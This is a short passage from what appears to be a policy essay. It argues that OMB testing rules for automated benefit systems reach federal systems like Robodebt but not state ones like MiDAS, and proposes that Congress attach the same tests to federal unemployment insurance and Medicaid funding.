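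This would cover a federal system like Robodebt but not a state system like MiDAS, because OMB's memoranda do not bind states. Congress could require the same tests as a condition of the federal money that states use to run unemployment insurance and Medicaid. The Department of Labor and CMS already supervise those programs, so they could check the results before a state turned the software on.
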